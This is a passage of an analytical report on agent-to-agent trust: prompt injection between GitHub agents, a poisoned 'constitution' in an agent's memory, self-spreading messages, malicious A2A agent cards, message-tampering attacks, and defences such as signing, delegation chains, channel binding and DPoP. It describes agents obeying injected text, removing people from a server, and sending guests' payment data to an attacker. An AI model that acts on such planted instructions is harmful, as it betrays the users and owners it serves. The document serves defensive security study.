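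GitHub's automation checked that such a comment came from someone with trusted status. But the triage agent posted its comments from an ordinary user account with collaborator status. Lisichkin, a researcher at Pillar Security, wrote a proposed change whose description presented calling the powerful agent as a routine step under the project's contribution rules. The triage agent posted the comment as requested, and the powerful agent started carrying out Lisichkin's instructions.

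The automation correctly identified which account posted the comment but had no record of who wrote it. It treated the account's status as permission to follow any instructions in the comment. The bank in the invoice example has the same problem when it verifies the payments agent but has no information about the email.

Lisichkin showed that an attacker could use the powerful agent's credentials to edit other people's comments and approve code changes. The attacker could then fake a history in which a colleague asked for a review and the malicious change passed it. Google strengthened the repository's protections but declined to pay a reward, because a human maintainer would still have had to accept the change. That requirement does limit the damage, although the fake history would be meant to persuade the maintainer to accept the change.

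Within days of the discovery, the project added another pair of agents with the same weakness. One analysed problem reports from the public, and the other wrote fixes when a trusted account posted a command. The first agent again used the trusted account, so an outsider could get it to post the command. The second also had access to Google Cloud credentials. Google again judged that an internal review step reduced the danger, and confirmed a fix on 21 July. Lisichkin argues that each part of the original system was defensible on its own, which helps explain how the same weakness could appear twice.

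Pillar Security describes this as the first practical case of one agent attacking another in a production system. The agents and their permissions were real, but Lisichkin ran the attack on a copy of the set-up, using accounts created for the test. A different researcher had already got the triage agent on Google's own repository to post text of their choosing. Together, these results are convincing evidence that the real system was open to attack, but not that anyone carried out the full attack there.

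An agent's memory can also give a stranger's words more authority than they should have. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the document and later added new rules. Ash followed them as if they were part of the text it had agreed to. It tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

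### How often the error leads to harm

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence that these dangers have limits. It studies messages that lead an agent to adopt an idea or carry out an action, and then to pass the message on. To find effective messages, the researchers had a language model write many variants, tested how well each spread, and repeatedly modified the best.

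In one experiment, an agent carrying such a message talked to a fresh agent. The researchers then wiped both agents' conversations, leaving only their saved files, and introduced the newly affected agent to another. The best messages kept spreading at a fairly steady rate along the chain. Agents that saved the message in a file that became part of their standing instructions passed it on successfully 55% of the time. The rate was 17% for agents that saved it in an ordinary file, mostly because they did not try to spread it. The agents picked the file themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits what happened with Ash's constitution.

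Papadopoulos and colleagues almost completely stopped the spread by adding a short paragraph to the agents' instructions warning them about self-spreading patterns of thought. The warning held up even when the researchers evolved new messages specifically to defeat it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the affected agent to clean up its own files. Telling agents that they were talking on a social network also reduced the spread considerably, because they trusted the messages less.

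Susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the same methods produced no message that spread well there. They found several attempts on the real Moltbook, none very successful. They conclude that the threat is real but currently limited.

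This is good news about self-copying messages, but it may not extend to the other cases in this section. A warning can describe the conspicuous feature of a self-copying message, which is the instruction to copy it. The email about the supplier's new bank details has no feature that conspicuous, and neither does an impostor's request for something a real owner might want. The experiments were also somewhat artificial, since most of the agents in the chain had little else to do and the researchers had tuned the messages mainly to two models.

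None of these studies can show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. A single case, such as Ash's or ServiceNow's, proves that a particular system can fail. Sandbox tests add a success rate, but only for the set-ups the researchers chose. The researchers were also looking for failures. Shapira and colleagues encouraged participants to break the agents, though they also report several attempts that the agents resisted, including one to get help with faking an email's sender. Estimating that frequency would require reports of real incidents and a count of the agents in use.

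### Agents compared with human victims

Ash's case closely resembles the Arup fraud. Both the employee and the agent distrusted the first approach, then accepted the same impostor on a new channel because the name and manner seemed right. The comment on Google's repository resembles a message from a hijacked Signal account because the account was genuine but the words came from someone else.

The Arup case differs because the employee still remembered the suspicious email during the video call, so the fraudsters had to overcome that doubt. Ash's impostor only had to open another channel, where the earlier suspicion hadn't carried over. A closer human parallel would be a caller who is turned away by one clerk and rings back until they reach another who hasn't heard about the first call. Companies deal with this by keeping a shared note of suspicious callers, and a similar record could be shared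 across an agent's separate conversations.

Some of the failures do not involve deception in any ordinary sense. For example, a program may send a task to the wrong agent because two agents have the same name. Training in how to spot fraud would not prevent this, and neither would a more sceptical model. Developers can remove this kind of error completely by changing the code, as they did for Nextcloud Talk, but nobody can completely remove an employee's habit of trusting a familiar name.

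Software also copies mistakes and repairs more exactly than people do, which gives an advantage to whoever acts first, attacker or defender. One shared secret worked for every ServiceNow customer that used the affected connections, whereas the Arup fraudsters would have had to prepare a new set of faces for the next company. But ServiceNow could fix most of its hosted systems within a week of the report, and an operator can add a warning like the one in *Mind Viruses* to every agent at once.

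The usual advice to people, to confirm who is asking, may need care when applied to agents. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) used the model Minimax-M3 to test ways to limit the influence of displayed identities in systems of cooperating agents. Hiding the identities helped most consistently, improving results in 20 of 24 comparisons. Proving that the identities were genuine increased the final harm in every system tested, because the agents could still see the names and now had more reason to defer to them. The tests covered only one model and a limited set of systems, but they suggest that an agent may treat proof of who sent a message as a reason to stop examining what the message asks for.

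## The case for signing messages

Ordinary code can verify a message's signature before the agent acts and stop the action if the check fails, so the check doesn't have to depend on a model's judgement about whom to trust.

The main argument for signing is that a signature can still be checked after the message has crossed any number of channels. Suppose that in the invoice example the supplier signs its message and every agent passes on the signed original along with its own summary. After three channels, the payments agent can check the supplier's signature itself, so it doesn't have to trust the agents in between to have copied the account number correctly. A thief who controls the supplier's mailbox would also need the supplier's private key to forge a signed message. The mail server's signature doesn't give this protection, because the server signs whatever leaves the mailbox.

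### Signing the supplier's message

Suppose the supplier's accounts software tells the customer where to pay invoice 1047. It could build and sign the message like this:

1. It fills in named fields: the sender, the recipient, the time, a random number that it will never use again (a nonce), and a reference to the previous message in the conversation. The body gives the invoice number, the amount and the account number.
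2. It converts all the fields into a fixed sequence of bytes.
3. It computes a signature from those bytes with its private key, and attaches the signature and the key's identifier.
4. The customer's software rebuilds the same bytes from the fields it received and checks the signature with the supplier's public key.
5. The customer's software also checks that it is the named recipient, that the message is recent enough and that the nonce is new.

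The reference to the previous message is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text it was computed from.

Most agent messages use a text format called JSON, in which the same data can be written in several ways. For step 2, Ghosh uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, the standard form developers also use to sign A2A agent cards. But two programs can still interpret the same bytes differently. Ghosh found that the number 1e400 becomes infinity in one JSON reader and causes an error in another, and that the network address 0127.0.0.1 can refer to different computers depending on the software. Ghosh's protocol therefore rejects ambiguous input, such as a message with two fields of the same name, before it checks anything else.

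These are the effects of some changes on the supplier's signature:

| Change after signing | Does the signature still verify? |
|---|---|
| A thief changes one digit of the account number | No |
| A thief changes the recipient | No |
| An agent rewrites "£48,000" as "48,000 GBP" | No, although the meaning is the same |
| A chat platform replaces straight quotation marks in the body with curly ones | No |
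| A program reorders the fields or adds spaces between them | Yes, because step 4 restores the fixed form |
| An agent posts the original beside its own comment | Yes, but the signature doesn't cover the comment |

The last row matters most in practice. If the payments agent verifies the original but takes the account number from the comment, the check achieves nothing, so the code that makes the payment has to read the number from the signed fields.

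Signatures are also strict enough that harmless reformatting can break them, and if this happens often, staff may learn to ignore the warnings. Developers can avoid most of these failures by sending the signed original as an attachment, which chat software usually doesn't alter.

### Finding the right key and protecting it

The customer can check the signature only if it knows which public key belongs to the supplier. If a public key arrives in the email about the new bank details, a signature that matches it shows only that the signer has the corresponding private key. The customer needs a key it obtained independently, perhaps when the two companies signed their contract, just as it would need an independently obtained phone number to call back.

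Checking an agent's signature is fairly easy inside one company, because the company runs all the agents and can give each one the others' public keys. It is much harder between thousands of companies that have never dealt with each other. One answer is a central registrar that records who holds which key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this suits agents badly, since they can be copied and retired at machine speed on platforms that don't trust one another. It proposes decentralised identifiers, which anyone can create from a public key without asking a registrar.

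A decentralised identifier can show that the same key signed today's message and last month's, but not which company holds the key. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers, so their framework adds a time-limited delegation that ties each agent to a responsible human. Someone still has to establish who that human is, so decentralised identifiers reduce the need for a registrar but don't remove the need for an independent check.

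Key theft is a more serious objection. A thief with the supplier's private key can sign new bank details that pass every check. The supplier then has to revoke the key, and customers have to check for revocations before they pay. Agents add a new risk, because hostile text might persuade an agent to disclose any key it can read.

Ghosh's protocol keeps all the keys in a separate signing service. When an agent submits a message, the service confirms that the "from" field matches the agent that submitted it, adds the time and a nonce, and signs the message. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but can still have the agent submit a false statement for signing. The signing service also becomes an attractive target, and Ghosh's guarantees do not hold if someone compromises it.

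### Genuine messages in the wrong place

If a signature covered only the body of a message, a thief could reuse the message unaltered. Suppose the company has one payments agent in London and another in Dublin, and the finance director signs the instruction "Pay invoice 1047 today" for the London agent. A dishonest supplier who obtained the message could send a copy to the Dublin agent and be paid twice. If the signed fields name the London agent as the recipient, the Dublin agent can reject the copy.

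A signature also needs to tie a message to its conversation. Suppose the director answers a request to buy a £200 printer with a signed message reading "Approved". If the signature covers only that word, someone could place the reply under a request to change the supplier's bank details. Signing a hash of the printer request along with the reply prevents this, because the hash won't match the request about bank details.

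An attacker can also resend a genuine message to its intended recipient. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) lists this among the threats to A2A. Someone who captures a valid task request can send it again, and the server may repeat the task. The server can prevent this by recording every nonce it has accepted and refusing repeats. To avoid keeping the list forever, it can accept only messages signed within, say, the past ten minutes and delete older nonces. Ghosh points out that the list must survive a restart, and that all the servers answering for one agent must share it. Otherwise an attacker could wait for a restart or send the second copy to a different server.

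A ten-minute limit works for two programs in direct contact, but it can be too short when provenance has to carry across channels, because the supplier's message might sit in an inbox all weekend before the payments agent sees it. The company could accept messages for 30 days, but the payments agent would then have to store nonces for 30 days. Whichever limit the company chooses, the agent should also record that it has paid invoice 1047, because the supplier might legitimately send a second, newly signed reminder.

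### What A2A's signed cards protect

A2A provides for signatures on agent cards, but not on the messages agents exchange. Signing the card helps against an attack that Ghumare calls shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send their work. A client that checks the signature with the right key will detect the change. But the card's signature does not show who wrote the tasks the client later sends.

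The signature on a card can include a web address for fetching the public key. An attacker's card can point to the attacker's own key, so a client that trusts whatever address it finds there makes the same mistake as a victim of callback phishing. The client should use a key it already holds, or check that the address belongs to the expected organisation.

Signing is also optional. In AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, server developers can choose to sign their cards and client developers can separately choose to verify cards, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. If a client accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can change a card and remove its signature. A client can't reject every unsigned card while few operators sign them, but it could require a signature from any agent that has signed before, and for any task that involves money.

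A valid signature from the right organisation doesn't make a card's text safe for a model to read. The name, description and list of skills usually go into the context window of the agent that is choosing where to send a task, so they can carry instructions. In LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a tester asked a host agent what one pound was worth in US dollars and gave it four agents to choose from, including a currency converter and "RogueAgent". RogueAgent's description contained a claim that it could do everything and an instruction to always pick it. The host wrote in its reasoning that the currency converter was the most appropriate choice, but it picked RogueAgent.

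Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* demonstrates a more damaging version of the attack with a hotel booking. The poisoned card led the host agent to send the guest's name, travel details and payment card information to an attacker's address, and then to delegate the booking as normal. Neither demonstration measured how often the attack works. In both cases, the malicious agent's operator could have signed the agent's card, and the signature would have passed verification.

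Public examples of malicious agent cards seem to be rare so far. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a scan of 36.1 million internet domains that found 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction to make an agent called Einstein the top recommendation for certain cryptocurrency tools. The scan couldn't count cards on private company networks, where many agents may run.

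Guirao Aguilera and colleagues treat a card's signature and the safety of its text as separate matters, and built a tool that checks the text. The results of the tool's language-model check varied widely by model. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also nearly half of the benign cards. A signature check is far more predictable, but it can't detect a hostile instruction that the signer included.

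### Signed requests and payment mandates

Other standards and add-ons sign more than the card. RFC 9421 is an internet standard for signing chosen parts of an HTTP request, such as its address and selected headers. The Agent Network Protocol, an alternative to A2A, uses it to sign requests between agents and adds a time limit and a record of nonces, according to Ghosh. The protocol also states that authentication alone does not imply business authority.

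An HTTP signature travels in the request's headers, so a program can lose it as easily as it can lose an A2A credential. To recheck the signature later, the program has to keep every part of the request that the signature covers. JACS's *A2A Quickstart* describes an add-on that instead signs each A2A artifact, the output of a task. The signature stays with the artifact after the connection closes, and a recipient can check it offline.

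The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates, which Ghosh describes as records of who authorised a purchase, under what conditions and until when. A shop that receives a mandate can check the buyer's permission directly instead of trusting the buying agent. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent uses similar credentials. In the invoice example, a mandate is more useful than a signed card because it lets the recipient check whether anyone approved the payment.

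### A chain of permissions for the invoice

When one agent passes work to another, it may also need to pass on part of its authority. A delegation chain is a sequence of grants that records how authority moved from a person to each agent. In a well-designed chain, each grant can narrow the one before it but never widen it.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) states that each signed grant in such a chain contains the issuer's key, the party receiving the authority, the intended audience, the scope, the start and end times, an identifier and a hash of the message. The hash prevents anyone from moving a grant from one message to another.

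Suppose the finance director approves payment of the supplier's invoice on Monday, before the email about new bank details arrives:

| Grant | Signed by | Given to | Maximum payment | Permitted account | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance director | Planning agent | £50,000 for invoice 1047 | Supplier's existing account | Friday, 17:00 |
| 2 | Planning agent | Payments agent | £48,000 for invoice 1047 | Supplier's existing account | Wednesday, 17:00 |

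Before a payment goes out, ordinary code checks both signatures and confirms that the planning agent, which received the first grant, also signed the second. It compares every limit in the second grant with those in the first, then checks that the payment falls within the second grant's limits. A payment of £48,000 to the existing account on Tuesday passes.

Suppose the email misleads the planning agent, which puts the thief's account number in the second grant. The planning agent's signature is valid, but the check fails because the director permitted payment only to the existing account. The check would also fail if the planning agent raised the limit to £60,000 or extended the deadline to the following week. To pay the new account, the company needs a new first grant from someone entitled to approve the change. The thief's email might still fool that person, and then every later check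 would pass.

The chain also helps with the step where a report of someone's request became an instruction to carry it out. The planning agent can write any instruction, but it can't create authority it never received. If the bank also received the chain, it could run the same checks without relying on the payments agent.

Older systems called macaroons, Biscuit and UCAN let the holder of a credential add restrictions before passing it on. In these systems, the delegating party holds the key used to delegate. In Ghosh's version, the signing service holds the keys and checks each grant before signing it, and the recipient then checks the whole chain again. A named person must approve the exact terms of a first grant, which can forbid further delegation. In Ghosh's example, Alice approves refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour, and the agent that receives this authority can't pass it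 on.

These checks work best on limits that code can compare. A program can easily check that £48,000 is less than £50,000, but it can't reliably determine whether "reasonable travel costs" is narrower than "expenses for the Berlin project". Companies that want enforceable chains therefore have to write permissions as amounts, accounts, dates and other fixed values.

### Attacks that alter messages between agents

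Two studies measured what an attacker can do by changing unsigned messages. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker could intercept and alter only the messages sent to one agent, the victim, and couldn't tamper with the other agents or their tools. A separate language model read each intercepted message, judged how well the attack was going and wrote the next instruction for the victim.

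The groups answered science questions or wrote code, using two agent frameworks and four ways of connecting the agents. In some tests the attacker tried to make the group refuse every request. In others it tried to change the answers, or to make otherwise normal code include a function that scanned the user's files. Success rates ranged from 40.7% to 99.3%, even though the attacker needed access to only one agent's incoming messages. The agents ran on GPT-4o, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current models.

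In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the changes harder to notice. They trained a small model to plan an attack over several rounds of conversation and to leave some messages alone to avoid suspicion. Each altered message had to stay close to the original in meaning and wording. The attacks succeeded in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases across six kinds of task and three arrangements of agents.

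Yan and colleagues tested only one defence, another language model that inspected messages for signs of tampering. The attack often got past it, because small, plausible edits are the hardest for such a checker to detect. If the sender had signed its messages with a key that the attacker didn't have, even the smallest edit would have made a signature check fail, however natural the new wording.

Both studies assume an attacker who can already read and change the messages. TLS prevents this on an ordinary connection between two machines. Yan and colleagues note that popular frameworks mainly pass messages between agents inside the same code environment, where a network attacker can't reach them. The danger is greater when a chat platform, message queue or shared memory file holds the text in readable form between agents. TLS doesn't protect the text there, but a signature still does.

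Neither study tested signatures, so the conclusion that signing would stop these edits rests on cryptography and not on an experiment with agents. That conclusion is strong as long as the keys stay secret and recipients reject messages that fail the signature check. An attacker could still delay or delete a message, but if each message includes the hash of the previous one, the recipient can detect a deletion when the next message arrives.

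### A test of signing on six agents

Paul and Nandy (2026) tested signing in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, an ICML workshop paper. They built a six-agent system to analyse financial documents, with an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They devised 14 kinds of prompt injection, wrote 50 versions of each and tried them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now old models. For each kind of attack, they reported the highest success rate among the three models.

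In the baseline system, the only protection was text in the agents' instructions telling them to reject unauthorised requests. Paul and Nandy then added a signature to every message between agents, along with a provenance record that named the originating agent, the task and the earlier contributors. Recipients verified the signatures and quarantined unsigned messages. The success rates were:

| Where the attack enters | Baseline | With signing and provenance records |
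|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% |
| Tool outputs, including documents | 43% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% |
| The orchestrator's coordination of the group | 28% | 18% |

The fall from 31% to 2.8% is the 91% reduction the paper reports for attacks between agents. Signing added only three milliseconds per message. The results in the first two rows are also expected, because signing messages between agents can't make a hostile document safe to read.

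The 91% figure is harder to accept as the effect of signatures alone. The 31% baseline is the average success rate of four kinds of attack. Paul and Nandy explain how signing prevents three of them, but not how it would prevent the fourth, in which an agent sends so much text that it pushes the recipient's instructions out of the context window. That attack succeeded 28% of the time in the baseline. If signing had stopped the other three completely and had no effect on the fourth, the average would be 7%, not 2.8%. The provenance records may have helped, but Paul and Nandy never tested them separately from the signatures.

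Paul and Nandy say signing prevents three attacks, but it may not stop one of them, "response poisoning", in which a compromised agent puts hostile instructions in its own output. They reason that injected instructions would lack a valid signature, but the instructions would have one if the system signs the compromised agent's output as usual. On Google's repository, the triage agent posted Lisichkin's command from its real account, and a signature made with that agent's key would also have been genuine. A recipient could catch this only by also requiring a signature from someone entitled to give the command.

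Some of the paper's other figures are also inconsistent. It gives an overall attack success rate of 4.2% with all four of its proposed defences in place, but its rates for the separate categories average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks in each. The result is therefore encouraging evidence that agents should reject unsigned internal messages, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A more useful experiment would report separate results for forged, altered and replayed messages, and for hostile messages that a compromised agent had validly signed.

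## The case for binding credentials to the connection

A signature shows who wrote a message, but most servers decide what a caller may do by checking the credential it presents. A thief who can use that credential doesn't need to forge anything. In the invoice example, whoever holds the payments agent's credential for the bank can send payment instructions that the bank will attribute to the company. Any bearer token likewise works for whoever holds it.

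Supporters of channel binding argue that a credential should work only on the connection where its owner presented it. A stolen or relayed copy then fails, even if the attacker has completely deceived the owner. As with signatures, ordinary code does the checking, which happens during login.

### How an attacker relays a login

Many login methods avoid sending a secret over the network. Suppose the payments agent and the bank share a secret key, K. The bank sends a nonce, and the agent replies with HMAC(K, nonce), a short tag computed from the key and the nonce. The bank computes the tag itself and checks that the two match. An eavesdropper never sees K, and can't reuse an old tag because the bank picks a new nonce every time.

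An attacker can still get in by passing messages along as they arrive:

1. The attacker changes the bank's address in the agent's settings to that of a server the attacker runs. The agent opens a TLS connection to this server, which has a valid certificate for its own name, so TLS raises no alarm.
2. The attacker opens another TLS connection to the real bank and asks to log in as the payments agent.
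3. The bank sends the nonce 7319, and the attacker forwards it to the agent.
4. The agent replies with HMAC(K, 7319), and the attacker forwards this to the bank.
5. The tag is correct, so the bank accepts the login. The attacker can now send payment instructions.

This is a relay attack. Both TLS connections kept outsiders out, but the attacker was at one end of each. Fraudsters do something similar when they phone a bank's customer, start logging in to the customer's account, and ask the customer to read out the code the bank has just texted.

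*Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2014), a paper on attacks against TLS logins, lists three situations that allow a relay: the client uses the same credential on encrypted and unencrypted connections, uses it on several servers, one of which is malicious, or fails to check a server's certificate properly. An agent that connects to dozens of tools has many chances to make one of these mistakes.

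### Adding the connection to the tag

Both ends of a TLS connection can compute a value, cb, that is unique to that connection. The client can fix the problem by including cb in its reply, which becomes HMAC(K, nonce ‖ cb), where ‖ means "followed by".

Suppose cb is 52c1 on the agent's connection to the attacker and e08d on the attacker's connection to the bank. The agent sends HMAC(K, 7319 ‖ 52c1). The bank uses its own connection's value to compute HMAC(K, 7319 ‖ e08d). The tags don't match, so the bank refuses the login. Without K, the attacker can't compute the tag the bank expects, even though it knows both values of cb. If the agent had connected directly to the bank, both would have used the same cb and the login would have worked.

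The agent is still talking to the attacker, who could pretend that the login succeeded and ask for details of the invoice. To prevent this, the bank can send back its own tag, which the agent can check before it sends anything confidential.

The internet standard RFC 5056, *On the Use of Channel Bindings to Secure Channels* (Williams, 2007), defines channel binding as a way to establish that nobody sits between two parties who log in at one software layer and rely on a secure connection at a lower layer. In the example, the parties exchange tags at the higher layer, and TLS is the lower one. "Channel" here means a secure network connection, not an email thread or a chat room.

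Williams distinguishes two kinds of channel binding. A unique channel binding identifies one connection at one time. An end-point channel binding identifies one or both ends, for instance by the server's certificate, and can be the same for every connection to that server. Either would stop the relay above, because the attacker's server has a different certificate from the bank's.

End-point binding can be too weak when several users share an end point. Williams gives the example of a computer whose users all reach a file server through connections with the same end-point value. If the server lets a returning user skip the full login, one user could open a new connection and claim to be another. Agents that share a machine could have the same problem.

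Some connection identifiers, such as TLS session IDs, are useless for channel binding. The server assigns the session ID, so an attacker who poses as the server can give the victim the same ID that the real server gave the attacker. Channel binding therefore depends on a value that the attacker can't force to be equal on two connections, which engineers have found surprisingly hard to provide.

### Attacks and repairs since 2002

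In 2002, engineers were trying to protect older login methods by running them inside an encrypted tunnel. *Man-in-the-Middle in Tunnelled Authentication* (Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg, 2002) showed that this could make a good login method less secure. One of its examples was the method mobile phones use to join a network. The attacker opens a tunnel to the login server of a wireless network, then poses as a mobile network to the victim's phone. The phone responds to the login challenge as usual, and the attacker sends its responses through the tunnel. The wireless network then admits the attacker as the victim.

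The phone's login method was sound on its own and produced strong encryption keys. But the new designs ignored those keys and protected the session with keys from the tunnel, which the attacker had opened. Asokan (2003), in *Man-in-the-middle attacks in tunneled authentication protocols*, called this "a rather obvious flaw" and was surprised that so many protocols had it.

Asokan and colleagues proposed combining the secret from the login with the secret from the tunnel. The two ends could derive the session's keys from both secrets, or use both to compute a check value and compare the results. An attacker in the middle knows the tunnel's secret but not the login's. Asokan and colleagues also warned that the check value would not reveal an attacker who could give two tunnels the same secret. They did not recommend the method for passwords, because an attacker could use the check values to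 test guesses.

*Channel Bindings for TLS* (Altman, Williams and Zhu, 2010; RFC 5929) describes standard values for channel binding in TLS, two of which matter here. The value "tls-server-end-point" is a hash of the server's certificate, so it identifies an endpoint. The value "tls-unique" was meant to identify a connection. It was the first "Finished" message sent in the handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up a TLS connection. Each side sends a Finished message near the end of the handshake, containing a fingerprint of what the two sides have exchanged so far.

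In 2014, Bhargavan and colleagues found a way to give two connections the same tls-unique value. The attack relies on session resumption, a shortcut that lets a client reconnect to a server without repeating the full handshake:

1. The client connects to the attacker's server, and the attacker connects to the real server. The attacker passes on the random numbers that each side contributes. The client then encrypts a secret for the attacker, who decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the real server. Both connections now have the same master secret, from which TLS derives its keys. Their Finished messages still differ, because the two servers sent different certificates.
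2. The client reconnects using resumption, and the attacker forwards every message unchanged. This shorter handshake checks that both sides know the master secret but doesn't include the certificates. The Finished messages are therefore identical on the two connections, and so is tls-unique.
3. The client logs in with a method such as SCRAM, which mail and chat servers use. SCRAM includes tls-unique in its tags, but the values now match, so the attacker can relay the login.

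The name "triple handshake" comes from a version of the attack that adds a third handshake, in which the server asks for the client's certificate. Bhargavan and colleagues found that most of the client programs they tested silently accepted a change of server at that point. They also broke Channel ID, a system in Chrome and on Google's servers that tied web cookies to a key held by the browser. All these attacks require the client to accept the attacker's certificate for the first connection, which it might do if it has a legitimate reason to use the malicious server.

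PEAP, a wireless login protocol, used the kind of combined key that Asokan and colleagues proposed, and it failed too. When a device moved between access points, PEAP skipped the inner login and replaced that login's secret with zeros, so the combined key depended only on the tunnel's secret, which the attacker knew.

The repair was to compute the master secret partly from a hash of the handshake, including the certificates, so that connections with different certificates have different master secrets. *Channel Bindings for TLS 1.3* (Whited, 2022), the standard RFC 9266, replaces tls-unique with "tls-exporter" for TLS 1.3. The TLS software derives 32 bytes from the connection's secrets and a fixed label, and both ends use the result as cb. TLS 1.3 always gives each connection a unique master secret. Older versions need the repair, and even then tls-exporter isn't available on a connection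 that allows renegotiation, the feature behind the third handshake.

Whited also permits only one login per connection. The value identifies the connection but not the login, so if a connection carried several logins, an attacker might replay a message from one in another. A platform that logs in to a server on behalf of 50 users would therefore need 50 connections instead of one shared connection.

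This record supports the basic idea, because none of these attacks forged a tag. They succeeded by making two connections look the same, as Asokan and colleagues had warned in 2002. The record also shows how much the method depends on details that application developers rarely see. Altman and colleagues had to change the official definition of tls-unique because the first company to implement it had built something different. In 2013, knowing that an application used channel binding would have given little assurance that it was secure, but a developer who uses TLS 1.3 and tls-exporter today avoids the known attacks.

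### Tying a token to a key

A tag can include a connection's value because the client computes a new tag for every login. The client sends a bearer token unchanged each time, so the token cannot include that value. Engineers instead tie the token to a private key and require the client to prove that it holds the key each time it uses the token.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe the main method for web requests. OAuth is a standard by which a program gets an access token to act on someone's behalf without learning their password. With DPoP, the client creates a pair of keys and shows the public one when it asks for a token. The authorisation server, which issues tokens, ties the token to that key. For every later request, the client signs a new proof with these fields:

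| Field | What it contains | What the receiving server checks |
|---|---|---|
| jwk | The client's public key | The signature matches this key, and the token belongs to it |
| htm | The type of HTTP request, such as POST | It matches the current request |
| htu | The web address of the request | It matches the address that received the request |
| iat | The time the client made the proof | It is recent enough |
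| jti | An identifier for this proof | The server can refuse one it has already seen |
| ath | A hash of the access token | It matches the token in the request |
| nonce | A value from the server, if the server supplied one | It matches the value supplied |

A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key. If the agent sends its bank token to an attacker's server, the proof's htu field contains the attacker's address, so the bank will refuse the proof. However, DPoP doesn't identify the connection. If an attacker gets a false certificate for the bank's address and the agent accepts it, the proof will contain the right address, and the attacker can forward it to the bank along with the token. Fett and colleagues rely on TLS to prevent this.

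A mutual-TLS token instead contains a hash of the client's certificate, which the authorisation server puts in a field called x5t#S256. Each time the client uses the token, the receiving server compares this hash with the certificate that the client presented on the current connection. The client also has to sign the handshake with its private key. Because the handshake includes the server's certificate, a relay that uses a false server certificate fails, as it does with channel binding. DPoP exists partly because client certificates are awkward for people to use in web browsers, but this matters less for agents, since a company can install certificates on its own machines.

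The methods compare as follows, assuming that the keys stay secret:

| Attack on the payments agent | Bearer token | DPoP token | Login tied to the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the credential from a log | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| The agent sends its bank credential to the attacker's address | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| An attacker with a false certificate for the bank relays the request | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
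| Hostile text persuades the agent to make the payment itself | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Hostile text that hijacks an agent still succeeds, as it does against message signatures, because the agent's own software signs the request. Fett and colleagues note that hostile code running in a web page can get proofs signed there, including some with future dates for later use from another computer. A server can stop attackers from preparing proofs in advance by requiring an unpredictable nonce, but there is probably no good defence at this level against code that uses the key while running in the page.

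### What MCP and A2A servers use in 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) still uses bearer tokens. Its *Authorization* specification (2026), part of the July release, makes authorisation optional. Where an MCP server supports it, the client sends a bearer token with every HTTP request, and the server must check that the token was meant for that server. This check prevents a malicious server from reusing a token meant for it on a different server, but it doesn't prevent a thief from using a stolen token on the server it was meant for. DPoP isn't among the standards the specification is based on.

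Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the July release requires clients to check which authorisation server sent a response, if the response names one. A client's own credentials also stay bound to the authorisation server that issued them. These rules help a client avoid mixing up two authorisation servers, but the resulting access token still works for whoever holds it.

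In August, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project announced plans to finish its DPoP specification and promote its use, several months after listing a DPoP proposal as under review. The latest roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), updated on 16 November, still lists DPoP as unfinished. The target date for the next release has moved from December to 30 March 2027. In the roadmap, the project also acknowledges that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". A separate draft, *EPOP* (2026), would extend key-bound tokens to MCP and to several systems that don't use HTTP.

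Many public servers don't ask for any credential at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the internet:

| Login method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports worse results from a smaller audit, in which 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth. Some of the fixed tokens it found were predictable or empty. In a larger group of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that offered to run operating system commands without a credential.

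OAuth doesn't guarantee a secure login either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each. They could test only servers that let new clients register automatically, so the result may not apply to private company systems. Still, an operator whose server accepts anyone would gain more from requiring an ordinary token than from waiting for DPoP.

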